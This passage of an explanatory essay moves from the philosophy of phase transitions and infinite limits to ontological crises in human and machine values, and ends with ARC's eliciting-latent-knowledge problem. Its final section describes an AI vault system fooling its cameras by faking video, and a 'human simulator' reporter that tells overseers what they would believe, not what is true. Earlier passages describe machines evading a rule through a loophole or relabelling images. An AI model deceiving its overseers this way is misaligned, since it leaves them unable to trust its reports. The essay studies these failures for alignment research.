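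Butterfield (2011) recalls in *Less is Different* that physicists voted on the matter at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals. In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender stated the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true as they stand: real systems are finite, they have phase transitions, a phase transition requires a singularity, and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions correctly.

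### Why a finite body has no singularity

By the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of an arrangement s of a body's parts is proportional to e^(−H(s)/kT), where H(s) is the arrangement's energy. The sum of these terms over all arrangements is the partition function Z, which determines the free energy F:

Z = Σₛ e^(−H(s)/kT)

F = −kT ln Z

Differentiating F gives the body's thermodynamic quantities. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each of N sites has a spin of +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins have less energy when aligned, and an external magnetic field favours one direction. The spins have 2ᴺ possible arrangements, so Z is a finite sum. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with the temperature and the field, so Z and its logarithm do too, and no derivative of F can jump or become infinite. This argument requires a finite sum, because an infinite sum of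 smooth terms need not be smooth.

The average magnetisation of a single spin is tanh h, where h is the spin's energy in the field divided by kT. It rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as the field reverses. The rise is steeper in a larger magnet below its critical temperature. If N spins turn over together like one large spin, the magnetisation is roughly tanh(Nh). At room temperature, the rise takes a field change of several hundred tesla for one electron spin, but only around 10⁻²⁰ tesla for 10²³ spins. No magnetometer can resolve a change anywhere near that small.

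Butterfield simplifies this curve to three straight lines. The function g_N(x) equals −1 up to x = −1/N, Nx from there to x = 1/N, and 1 after that.

| N | Width of the climb | Value at x = 0.001 | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 | Yes |
| 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | Yes |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | No |

The last column stays the same for every finite N and changes only at infinity. Butterfield thinks the puzzle comes from looking at that column alone. The function's values converge at every x, and an experimenter would have to control x to about 23 decimal places to distinguish N = 10²³ from a true jump. The convergence is not uniform, though. As N grows, the range of x with any error shrinks, but the largest error does not, because just to the right of zero g_N is close to 0 while the limit is 1.

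*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) points out that the claim that nature contains real singularities therefore goes beyond the evidence. We would need infinitely precise control to establish a true jump, and a measurement of infinity to establish an infinite response.

### Universality and the case for the infinite limit

Batterman does not accept that a steep but continuous change can stand in for a discontinuity. In passages that Lavis and colleagues quote, he argues that thermodynamics is right to represent phase transitions as singularities, and that without the infinite limit, statistical mechanics cannot establish that matter has distinct phases. He later called some of his talk of real physical singularities sloppy, and he accepts that a kettle contains finitely many molecules. His more durable claim, about explanation, is that mathematical singularities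 are crucial to understanding some emergent features of the world (Batterman 2009, *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*).

His main evidence is universality. As water heats in a sealed vessel, the liquid and vapour get closer in density, until the difference disappears at the critical point, about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, with β about 0.33, so halving the distance to T_c reduces it by about a fifth. Carbon dioxide and xenon have critical temperatures more than 300 degrees lower than water's but the same β. Some magnets also have this β, with magnetisation in place of the density difference. Physicists put all of these systems in one universality class. A system's class depends mainly on its number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes, and hardly at all on what the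 system is made of.

The renormalisation group, a method of repeated coarse-graining, explains why. Physicists replace each small block of spins with a single spin, for instance by majority vote, work out how the new spins interact, and repeat. Substances that start with different interactions approach the same fixed point, a set of interactions that the procedure leaves unchanged, and the behaviour near this point determines β. Each repetition leaves fewer spins, and Batterman concluded that reaching the fixed point takes infinitely many repetitions and therefore an infinite system. He challenged anyone who considers the infinite limit a mere convenience to show how to find the fixed point without it.

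Lavis and colleagues take up the challenge. Each repetition relates two finite systems, and a fixed point is the solution of an equation, which one can solve without iterating. A chain of spins is the simplest case. Let t = tanh(J/kT), where J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours. Adding up the terms for both values of every second spin leaves a chain half as long, with

t′ = t²

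A chain with t = 0.9 therefore becomes one with 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43. At a fixed point t = t², so t is 0 or 1, which correspond to infinite temperature and absolute zero respectively. Finding these fixed points doesn't require an infinite chain. The equations for more realistic systems usually require approximations and a computer.

This seems to answer the technical challenge, but part of Batterman's point still holds. Separate calculations for water, carbon dioxide and xenon could predict each one correctly without explaining why they agree. Lavis and colleagues themselves accept that the infinite limit identifies exact power laws and sorts systems into classes. By 2017 Batterman held that the explanation needs mathematical infinities but not infinite bodies, which is fairly close to their view.

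### Emergence before the limit

Butterfield uses phase transitions to argue that emergence, in the sense of novel and robust behaviour, is compatible with Nagel's kind of reduction. By letting N go to infinity, one can deduce the novel behaviour in its exact form. A weaker form of it is already present at finite N, and only this weaker form is physically real. Someone who insists on the exact form but refuses to take the limit will conclude that the reduction has failed. Butterfield gives four examples:

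| Example | What N counts | Behaviour in the limit | Behaviour at large finite N | Singular limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | Coloured arcs | Red and black equally likely | Almost equally likely | No |
| Fractals | Steps of construction | A fractional dimension | Looks fractal down to some scale | Yes |
| Superselection in quantum theory | Particles | Averages behave classically | Departures shrink as 1/N | No |
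| Phase transitions | Molecules or spins | A jump or an infinity | A very steep change | Yes |

Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel example shows how little the details can matter. Suppose a wheel's chance of stopping at a given point rises steadily from zero at one place on the rim to a maximum after a full turn. If the rim is divided into two equal arcs, one of each colour, the favoured colour comes up 75% of the time. With 36 equal arcs of alternating colour, it comes up only 51.4% of the time. Any other bias that varies smoothly around the rim also has almost no effect if there are enough arcs.

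Since two of the four limits are regular, emergence does not require a singular limit. Butterfield denies that a singular limit is sufficient either, and counts the Cantor set as a singular limit without emergence. The Cantor set is what remains of a line segment after one removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. At every finite stage the pieces are intervals, with a topological dimension of 1, but the limit contains no intervals and has a topological dimension of 0. Andrew Wayne uses the van der Pol oscillator to reach the same conclusion that a singular limit is not sufficient for emergence, and Butterfield also cites Belot and Hooker against inferring emergence from singular limits.

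Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite body has a phase transition if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. Taken literally, this implies that four spins in a square have a phase transition, so Mainwood suggests also requiring N to be large enough. This requirement makes "phase transition" a vague term, though Butterfield remarks that "boil" was already vague.

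Lavis and colleagues object that physicists often don't know the infinite system's behaviour, and estimate it by tracking how peaks grow in finite systems of increasing size. They prefer to call a body "large" if there is a range of temperatures close enough to the critical point for the power law to hold, but far enough away that the body's finite size doesn't round it off. The width of the rounded region shrinks as L^(−1/ν), where L is the body's width in atoms and ν is about 0.63 for the class that includes water. This gives about one part in 10¹² of the critical temperature for a cube of 10²³ atoms, and nearly 3% for a cube of 1,000 atoms. Computer simulations, which can handle only small systems, routinely show the rounding, and experimenters have detected it in thin films.

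Films also show that emergent behaviour can appear and then disappear. Near a critical point, fluctuations in distant parts of a body become correlated. A film behaves like a three-dimensional body while these correlations extend over much less than its thickness. Once they span the whole thickness, the film crosses over to the two-dimensional universality class. In an Ising magnet, this changes the magnetization exponent β from about 0.33 to 0.125. An experimenter who stopped measuring before the crossover would extrapolate the three-dimensional law to temperatures closer to the critical point, where it no longer holds.

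### Approximation and idealisation

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes two things physicists may be doing when they let the number of particles N go to infinity. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For a stone falling through thin air, "its speed is gt" is an approximation, while an imaginary stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation. One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by discarding the other system and keeping the description, but not every approximation has a suitable idealisation.

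Norton illustrates the difficulty with the ratio of surface area to volume. Stretching a sphere of radius 1 into a longer and longer capsule brings the ratio towards 2, which is also the ratio of the infinite cylinder that the capsule approaches. Stretching the sphere into an ellipsoid instead brings the ratio towards 3π/4, or about 2.36, although the shape still approaches the infinite cylinder. So 2.36 is a good approximation for a long ellipsoid, but the cylinder is a bad idealisation of one because its ratio is 2. If the sphere expands evenly, the ratio tends to 0 and there is no limiting shape, because every point on an infinitely large sphere would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and space contains no such points.

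Infinite bodies can be misleading in the same way. An infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, which violates determinism and the conservation of energy. Physicists exclude such solutions by adding conditions based on their knowledge of how finite bodies behave. Norton argues that the renormalisation group uses only approximations. Its coarse-graining step has to preserve the partition function, which is either zero or infinite for an infinite body, so the step makes sense only for finite bodies. He adds that if boiling really were discontinuous, it would refute the atomic theory of matter.

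Butterfield also points out that a large enough quantity of water would collapse under its own gravity, so models of boiling become unrealistic long before the number of molecules, N, reaches infinity. The limit is still useful because little changes between 10²³ molecules and, say, 10²⁵.

### Where the dispute stands

Norton later suggested, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, that much of the quarrel is a misunderstanding, because philosophers usually compare theories while physicists compare scales. It can be true both that thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics of many molecules and that the behaviour of many molecules is emergent relative to that of a few.

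Lavis and colleagues conclude that the thermodynamics of phase transitions reduces to the statistical mechanics of large finite systems in the sense of the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner model. The corrected version of thermodynamics allows quantities such as energy and volume to fluctuate slightly. They do not think thermodynamics is a regular limit of statistical mechanics, but they consider that irrelevant to whether it reduces. Palacios similarly argues that the infinite limit is useful but dispensable, because it gives a controllable approximation to finite systems. There is less agreement about how far these conclusions extend. Bouatta and Butterfield concede in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) that most systems have no well-defined infinite limit.

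Some still defend the view that infinity is essential. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems as a cornerstone* (2026) discusses John Earman's principle that an effect is not physically genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. It accepts that the magnetic response of a large finite magnet matches the infinite formula extremely accurately near the critical temperature, and stays finite at that temperature. But it holds that infinite systems may be essential for understanding the laws, and that they are needed to define what happens after an unlimited time. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as understanding finite bodies, since both sides agree on how those bodies behave.

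### "Solid" and "alive"

People treat "solid" and "alive" as sharp concepts, but a more accurate model may represent only differences of degree. The cited work does not discuss a machine's goals, so what follows is an inference from the physics.

Ice is a favourable case. Suppose a cluster of N water molecules is always either wholly frozen or wholly liquid, and ignore the effects of its surface. The heat needed to melt ice implies that the share of time the cluster spends as liquid rises from 10% to 90% over about 450/N degrees. This is 4.5 degrees for 100 molecules and less than 10⁻²¹ degrees for an ice cube. A machine whose model contained only molecules could therefore recover "frozen" for an ice cube with an error too small for any thermometer to detect. For the 100-molecule cluster, the machine could report the share of time it spends frozen, but people would have to decide what share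 is enough to call it frozen.

A large number of molecules does not always make a boundary sharp. *Emergence* (2025), a review, lists glasses among the materials that develop novel behaviour without any discontinuity as they cool. Molten glass gets stiffer, and engineers choose a viscosity at which to call it solid. The review also notes that a liquid can become a gas without any discontinuity by a route around the critical point. Suppose a machine's instructions forbid it to boil some water, because its owner doesn't want steam. The machine could still turn the water into steam without boiling it, by raising the pressure above 218 atmospheres, heating the water past 374 °C and then letting the pressure fall.

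Even a narrow margin matters if the goal gives the machine a reason to approach the boundary. A machine that has to keep medicine frozen as cheaply as possible will hold it just below the melting point, because further cooling uses more electricity. Its owner can allow for error by specifying a temperature two degrees colder, which adds little expense.

The boundary of "alive" is harder to draw than the boundary of "ice". A machine that manages organ transplants must not take vital organs from a living patient, but organs deteriorate with delay, which favours acting as early as the machine's definition of death permits. A human body has more than 10¹³ cells, but this large number doesn't sharpen the boundary as the number of molecules does for ice, because the cells don't all die together. Breathing, heartbeat and brain activity can stop at different times, and some tissues survive for hours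 afterwards. A wider safety margin protects donors but leaves fewer usable organs for recipients. Someone would still have to decide how wide the margin should be, even with a more accurate model of dying.

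## Warmth, responsibility and personhood

How wide the safety margin around "alive" should be depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so biology alone cannot settle it. Many of the concepts people use to state their values similarly describe something and also mark it as important. When a better theory replaces the description, people still have to work out whether the importance carries over. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should feel about the parts as they felt about the whole, unless a further consideration changes this.

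The name echoes "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for ordinary observations, such as the Sun appearing to rise. Similarly, someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still prefer them after learning what heat is. Arbital recommends this but does not predict that every agent will do it.

### Valuing warmth itself

The main example is an imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside to be warm, not just to feel warm in a coat, as most of us want our friends to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. When these people picture particles colliding, they feel nothing, however fast the particles move. Some conclude that heat was an illusion.

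According to Arbital, people's emotions attach automatically to the brain's built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is a basic quality, and not to models they learned later. So if thinking about disordered particles doesn't evoke a feeling of warmth, that isn't evidence that the warmth is missing. People who can't rewrite their emotions can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think about disordered particles. Nobody needs such a habit for socks, since anyone can see that a sock is a lot of threads woven into a certain shape. The link between brains and minds is much harder to picture, but Arbital applies the same argument to it.

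Even warmth requires some care. A swimming pool holding 50 tonnes of water at 10 °C contains about 38,000 times as much disordered kinetic energy as a kilogram of boiling water. If these people used "warmth" to mean the total of this energy, they would have to call the pool warmer. They already know that the boiling water is warmer, and old judgements about clear cases like this are enough to rule out total energy. The average energy per molecule is a better successor because it fits those judgements.

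The case is harder if they had always valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper as the same thing. A fire raises the body's temperature. A chilli contains capsaicin, which activates some of the same nerve receptors without raising the temperature of the mouth. By default, both would inherit the value, so these people would now value two physical things instead of one. But Arbital says the discovery might change how they feel about chillies, and then it is not obvious what should inherit the value.

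In the AXRP interview, Armstrong uses temperature to make a similar point, that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. "It feels hot today" has two successors, the physicist's temperature and the feeling of heat, which neuroscience studies. Chillies are hot only in the second sense. In ordinary weather the two agree well enough that nobody has to choose between them, but a machine told to keep a family warm could either turn up the heating or rub capsaicin cream on everyone. This resembles Field's view that Newton's "mass" partially denoted two quantities. Armstrong warns that physics may give a misleading impression because its concepts usually seem to have a single successor, though he adds that physicists may have discarded others.

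### Why a reduction cannot supply the rule

Someone might accept all the physics and still refuse to value moving particles. Arbital compares two agents that have each resolved the confusion about warmth. One has erased every feeling about warmth. The other values disordered kinetic energy as people once valued warmth. Both are coherent, and neither wants to become the other, so a confused person who only wants to be consistent has no reason to prefer either outcome.

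Applying De Blanc's formula U(φ(s)) here is an inference, but it helps show where the choice comes in. The map φ from new states to old ones can be judged by its predictions, but applying the old utility function U to the result is a separate step. An agent could accept the same φ, predict just as well, and still give every new state a utility of 0 because it had only ever valued warmth as a basic quality. Nagel's bridge laws leave the same gap, because purely descriptive premises can't establish what to value.

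"There is really no such thing as heat" therefore combines a fact, that heat isn't basic, with a recommendation to stop caring about it. Physics supports only the fact. Arbital argues against the recommendation by appealing to people who are still confused, on the grounds that it isn't very sensible to end up as an agent that values nothing. It acknowledges that this argument is in a sense circular, since "should" is itself one of the concepts that need rescuing. But it replies that the circle is consistent, because people who complete the rescue will still approve of it.

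This consistency is weak support, since the agent that erased its feelings also approves of what it did. The appeal works because people already care about warmth, friends or fairness and don't want to stop. That seems a good enough reason for people, but it would have no effect on a machine that lacked the inclination, so its designers would have to build the rescue in.

### Responsibility, and values that grew from mistakes

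Moral responsibility is one of Arbital's real cases. People blame one another for their choices, and many assume that a choice deserves blame only if it is free in some sense that prior causes would rule out. A participant in the discussion of *Ontological Crisis in Humans* observed that some people respond to physics by denying that humans are physical systems, others by revising their idea of free will to fit, and others by concluding that free will doesn't exist.

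The rescue principle favours revising the idea. Suppose that one driver hits a cyclist while reading a message, and another does so during a first epileptic seizure. (The example is not Arbital's.) Physical causes explain both collisions, but a better reason to watch the road, such as a police car behind, would have changed only what the first driver did. A physical system can respond to reasons, and defining responsibility by this ability matches most ordinary judgements about blame. The definition doesn't settle what blame is for. Convicting an innocent driver whom everybody believes to be guilty would deter others as well as convicting a guilty one, but it would be an injustice if the aim is to give people what they deserve.

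Some values may not be worth rescuing in the form people hold them. Suppose the warmth-lovers had adopted the caloric theory and decided that caloric fluid made warm things good. When scientists abandon caloric, these people could look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity. According to Arbital, it would be more appealing to go back to the original feeling about warmth and attach it to heat as scientists now understand it. Arbital applies the same reasoning to divine command theory, which holds that an act is right because God wills it. A person who loses faith can despair, search for the nearest thing to a god, or return to the moral feelings that the theory had organised.

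Going back is less attractive when a theory did not start from a factual mistake. In another example, Alice believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She can simply say that she owns whichever atoms are in her body at the time and keep the rest of her theory.

Arbital leaves open how many explicit moral theories to preserve. People are bad at constructing them, and a great many are incoherent or evil. But the belief that all sapient beings have rights is not innate, and people may have come to it through factual errors. Arbital credits Christian theology with an important role in the growth of opposition to slavery, so an atheist who discarded every conviction with a religious history might discard that opposition too. Arbital considers letting one person look at where each policy on preserving theories leads and report whether the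 result is horrifying. It also raises the objection that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future that placed little value on a glorious death in battle.

### Survival when a person divides

In these examples, people can still say what they want once they understand the facts. This is less clear for the concept of being the same person over time, which Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines. People rely on this concept when they save for their own old age, keep promises to particular individuals, and think it wrong to punish anyone but the person who committed the crime.

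Parfit's account starts from psychological connections and, as *Persons in Prospect* explains, builds on John Locke's theory that memory makes someone the same person. A woman today has direct memory connections to a girl twenty years ago if she can remember some of the girl's experiences. Parfit adds other connections, such as intentions that someone later carries out and traits of character that last. Connectedness comes in degrees. If nine tenths of the connections survived each year, about 12% would be left after twenty years and 0.5% after fifty. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose life she has entirely forgotten.

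On the psychological view that Parfit sets out, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it doesn't branch. Continuity branches when two later people are both continuous with the earlier one. This never happens in ordinary life, so nobody needed the everyday concept to cover it.

Parfit then imagines that surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both patients wake with the man's memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say that the man had survived, and it seems odd that he should die because the second one succeeded too. But he can't be identical to both patients, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people who could live on different continents. There is also no reason to say that he is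 one of them rather than the other.

The everyday concept gives no answer here. The condition about branching implies that the man no longer exists, but Parfit regards this as a choice of description, not a further fact about what happened. In Parfit's view, what the man has reason to care about is connectedness and continuity, and he has both with each patient. Identity can also hold without much of what matters. Parfit thought that the same embryo, raised in other circumstances, would have been the same person, but that the resulting adult would lack the relations to the actual one that make sameness important.

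The relation between personal identity and continuity somewhat resembles a limiting case in physics, though Parfit doesn't draw the comparison. Proper mass and relativistic mass agree at low speeds. Similarly, in lives that don't branch, a goal about a person's survival leads to nearly the same choices whether it refers to identity or to continuity. The newer concept, continuity, also explains why the concept of identity worked.

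The comparison with relativity does not extend to the size of the error. Relativity gives a formula for the error in Newtonian mechanics at each value of v/c. The number of people who continue a life jumps from one to two, so no small departure from ordinary life produces a small error in the concept. Connectedness varies by degree, but nobody has a unit for it, and the nine tenths above was an invented figure. Parfit also imagines surgeons replacing a growing percentage of someone's cells until the result is a copy of Greta Garbo. No known formula connects that percentage to how much of the person survives, and Parfit doubts that there is a sharp line to find.

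Whether someone survives an event may depend partly on our attitudes. Longenecker uses this "conventionalist" view of persons to interpret the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text in which people survive death by turning into roosters, cart-wheels and rat livers. If this view is right, a machine couldn't tell whether Parfit's patient had survived by examining the two half-brains alone. It would also have to consult people's attitudes, and it could change the answer by changing them.

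AI systems already divide routinely, since one system can run as many instances at once. In *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, Kulveit (2025) argues that these systems do not need a narrow idea of the self as a single instance, and may acquire one only because people model them on humans.

### Chimpanzees and Neanderthals

Even without surgery, a concept can fail to settle some cases once people know what its instances consist of. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts, and some animals have some of those parts. According to Arbital, chimpanzees have a brain built much like ours with a smaller frontal cortex, can reason about means and ends, and have empathy, but lack recursive language. If nobody disputes this, any definition of "person" in terms of such parts will still either include chimpanzees or exclude them, so whoever writes it decides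 a moral question, perhaps without noticing. The definitions below are illustrations and do not come from Arbital.

| A person is a being that… | Typical adult human | Newborn baby | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasons about means and ends and feels empathy | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| uses recursive language | Yes | Not yet | No |
| can feel pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| belongs to the human species | Yes | Yes | No |

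All four definitions agree about typical adults, so a machine that learned the concept only from typical adults could have learned any of them. As with carbon-14, knowing more about the parts would not settle which definition to use. Arbital illustrates how complicated such a decision can become with the range of things people consider when they think about chimpanzees.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly distinct from everything else. Some of the biggest fights concern fetuses and embryos, where the distinction is least clear. He asks what would have happened if many Neanderthals were still around, perhaps less intelligent than us in most ways but more intelligent in others, and indifferent to some of the things we value. People could then draw the boundary widely. For beings that don't exist yet, he suggests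 people could also decline to create cases that would undermine the principle.

So the concept of a person works as well as it does partly because the intermediate species died out. The range of cases it fits is a historical accident, and a machine that could build new kinds of mind could quickly create new intermediate cases.

### No true value to reach

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong rejects the idea that these puzzles have right answers that a sufficiently intelligent system could find. He thinks people have pieces of values, formed in many real and imagined situations, which contradict each other once someone tries to make them precise, and that there is no true essence of human value behind them. Concept extrapolation, his term for extending a concept to cases its original definition doesn't settle, is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, though no theory shows that it must fail.

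Armstrong's favourite success began with the American declaration that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not have votes for women in mind, but he thinks their words led fairly directly to the suffragettes. He also describes equality before the law as a simple rule that people derived from many inconsistent feelings about fairness. He suspects that if people dropped the rule and started again from the same feelings, they might end up with a quite different one.

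Those of us who call these extrapolations successful are judging them by values the extrapolations produced. Armstrong accepts that what counts as extrapolating well is itself a value judgement, which people must extrapolate too. So nobody can check the result against an independent answer, the way an engineer can check Newton's formula against Einstein's, though this doesn't make every outcome equally good.

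When a value has several plausible successor concepts, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces 1 point for one concept or 1.01 points for another. A machine that maximised total points would give all 100 units to the second. If it maximised the sum of the logarithms instead, it would give 50 units to each. It would never leave either concept with nothing, because the logarithm of a score falls without limit as the score approaches zero.

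The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that heirs can be directly opposed. One reading of a person's wishes might be that their bank balance should always be high, and another that it should be high until a certain date and low afterwards. No balance after that date would satisfy both. Armstrong replied that such a reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does, and that one can ignore it if there is no evidence for it. He conceded that the mixture doesn't work for strictly antagonistic values, such as valuing extreme suffering and valuing human happiness.

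### Wei Dai's doubts

All of this assumes that people know roughly how to carry a value from one ontology to another. Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* questions whether they have ever done it. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example, after which a former believer must rebuild a set of preferences. Dai considers this a mild crisis at most, because removing the gods from a world of gods, selves, other people and dumb matter changes it little compared with replacing it with a world of particles.

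A commenter answered that the change can be larger than it looks. A believer who ranked avoiding God's displeasure above everything else would rarely have decided anything by lower-ranked considerations alone, but after losing faith would have to decide everything by them. Another commenter thought it much harder to cope with learning that something isn't real than with learning that it isn't fundamental. That seems right, since people who valued warmth still have heat, while people who valued caloric valued something that doesn't exist.

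Dai also takes seriously the possibility that the crisis has no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of translating their values. But evolution put the human world model together haphazardly, so there may be no principled translation. This fits well with the suspicion, mentioned in the first section, that there are far too many solutions. If many translations fit and only taste favours any of them, someone who refuses to choose arbitrarily cannot accept any.

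One reply in the discussion is that our values already refer to the real world. The world produces a person's mental map, and the map produces a judgement, so combining the two processes gives a rule that takes the world as input and returns a value, with no translation needed. But every mistake in the map carries over to the combined rule. A convincing imitation of a happy friend produces the same map as a happy friend, so the rule returns the same value for both. Those who love warmth were trying to avoid this when they insisted on a warm world and not just a warm feeling.

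*Ontological Crises* (2018) adds that writers on AI usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. If so, the examples make the problem look easier than it is. Dai still sees some hope, because if selfishness, pain and pleasure all raise the same problem, a general method for moving between ontologies might settle several ethical questions at once.

### Why an optimiser leaves the domain

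People can manage with an incomplete concept of a person as long as nobody splits into two. The same gap is more serious in a powerful agent's goal, because the agent partly chooses which situations arise.

Suppose an old concept and its successor disagree about one plan in 10,000, and the old concept gives those plans the highest scores of all. Someone who uses the old concept to assess a randomly chosen plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will go wrong whenever its search includes one of the overrated plans. The chance of this is about 1% if it considers 100 plans, 63% if it considers 10,000, and more than 99.99% if it considers 100,000. The chance rises because the agent searches more plans, even though the concept is just as accurate as before. The same thing happened in the example of an optimiser aiming mirrors at a caustic.

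An agent can also separate things that used to go together. In an example from the AXRP interview, an AI system is rewarded for pictures of smiling people labeled "happy", while pictures of people who aren't smiling are labeled "sad". At first the faces and the words match perfectly, so the goal could refer to either. Then the system learns to change the text and can put "happy" on a miserable face. This new ability makes the goal ambiguous, even though the faces haven't changed.

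Social rules can fail in the same way. A participant in the discussion of *Ontological Crisis in Humans* asked what would happen to the ideal of weighing everyone's views equally if people could upload their minds to computers. An upload could presumably be copied as easily as a file, so a party that wanted to win an election would have a reason to make many copies of a loyal voter.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one story, the people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside ant colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In another, the people may take only actions that ants would recognise. This rules out the farms, but also antifungal treatment,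 and an infection destroys many colonies. Limiting an agent to actions its masters have concepts for makes it safer but prevents much of the help it could give.

In another story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, including whether they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question means anything, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. This is a problem for any proposal to give people what they would want if they knew more, though how serious a problem depends on how far the analogy holds. Conitzer allows that people might learn to understand much more with time and help from AI, but sees no reason to be confident that they could come to understand everything important.

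### Do people already keep their values?

The optimistic reply starts from experience. Physics students rarely change their taste in art or their feelings about their families after a first course in quantum mechanics, although the course replaces nearly everything they believed about matter. In the discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology*, Thane Ruthenis argued more generally that we did not stop valuing people when we found out that they are collections of atoms without immortal souls, but redefined what we valued in the new terms.

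The post is more pessimistic. It argues that human values grew out of messy rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, and that such rules tend not to survive a better understanding of the world. For example, someone who values not betting may find that value hard to keep after learning to see every action under uncertainty as a kind of bet. A commenter objected that betting is still a good category, since buying groceries carries very little risk and a wager carries a lot. The commenter seems right about this case, because people who learn a more general description can still draw the older distinctions they care about.

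Ruthenis went further and suggested that real values are fully robust to changes of ontology, or perhaps that being robust is what makes something a value. The second version is true by definition, so it offers little comfort, since anything people lost when their ontology changed would not count as one of their values. Another participant described a robot that cares only about pleasure and then learns that conscious experience is impossible in its universe. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to such a robot but saw no problem for the theory, because the robot would still have its values even though it could do nothing about them.

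The evidence from physics students shows that people can learn what valued things consist of without ceasing to value them, which is all that the warmth example requires. It is weaker evidence that people can translate their values into new terms. If Dai is right, the students kept thinking about their families in everyday terms and didn't move their values into quantum mechanics. They also didn't learn how to duplicate people, so they never had to decide what to do when the everyday terms gave no answer.

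New abilities have challenged people's values more than new theories have. For most of history, sex and having children were difficult to separate, and people valued them more or less together. Effective contraception let people have sex without having children. Most people who use it would say they have kept what they really cared about, but some religious traditions still hold that it gives up an essential part of what sex is for.

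## A vault camera and a predictor that knows more than its overseers

People who disagree about honour or personhood can still agree about whether a diamond is in a vault. Even that is hard to tell if their main source of information is a machine whose model of the vault is more accurate than theirs. This is the central example in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge by the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

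The imaginary vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI system operates the devices because doing so is too complicated for people. The system contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the system learns to predict their ratings. It then searches for actions whose predicted video it expects people to rate highly.

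Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the system would still search for whatever looks best, including ways to fool all the cameras at once.

To predict a faked video correctly, the predictor has to represent the fakery somewhere in its calculations, and that representation is its latent knowledge. ARC wants to train a reporter, an addition to the predictor that reads its internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

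### Translator and simulator

For simplicity, ARC assumes that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which represent the world as variables connected by probabilities. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

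The natural way to train the reporter is to use simple cases where people are certain what happened, and to reward answers that match theirs. At least two kinds of reporter would do this perfectly:

- A direct translator works out the values of the human variables from the predictor's variables. For the diamond, it finds the points that contain it and checks which place they belong to.
- A human simulator reads only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

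Their answers differ only when the evidence misleads people:

| What happens | What the video shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the video, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

Cases like the last one can't help in training, because people would mislabel them. The two reporters therefore get the same score, so the data gives no reason to choose the translator. Predictable labelling mistakes give the simulator a higher score. If people make 20 such mistakes in 10,000 cases, a perfect translator matches 9,980 of their answers and a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

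*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry for training methods that use only behaviour and do not favour any system over others that perform equally well. If the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, such a method may produce a simulator even when all the feedback was correct. If the feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will be a simulator.

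The first result shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a reporter's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the machine use the same variables, so the problem can arise even when they share an ontology. Different ontologies make it worse, because they can remove the advantages a translator would otherwise have over a simulator.

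### Penalties for bad reporters

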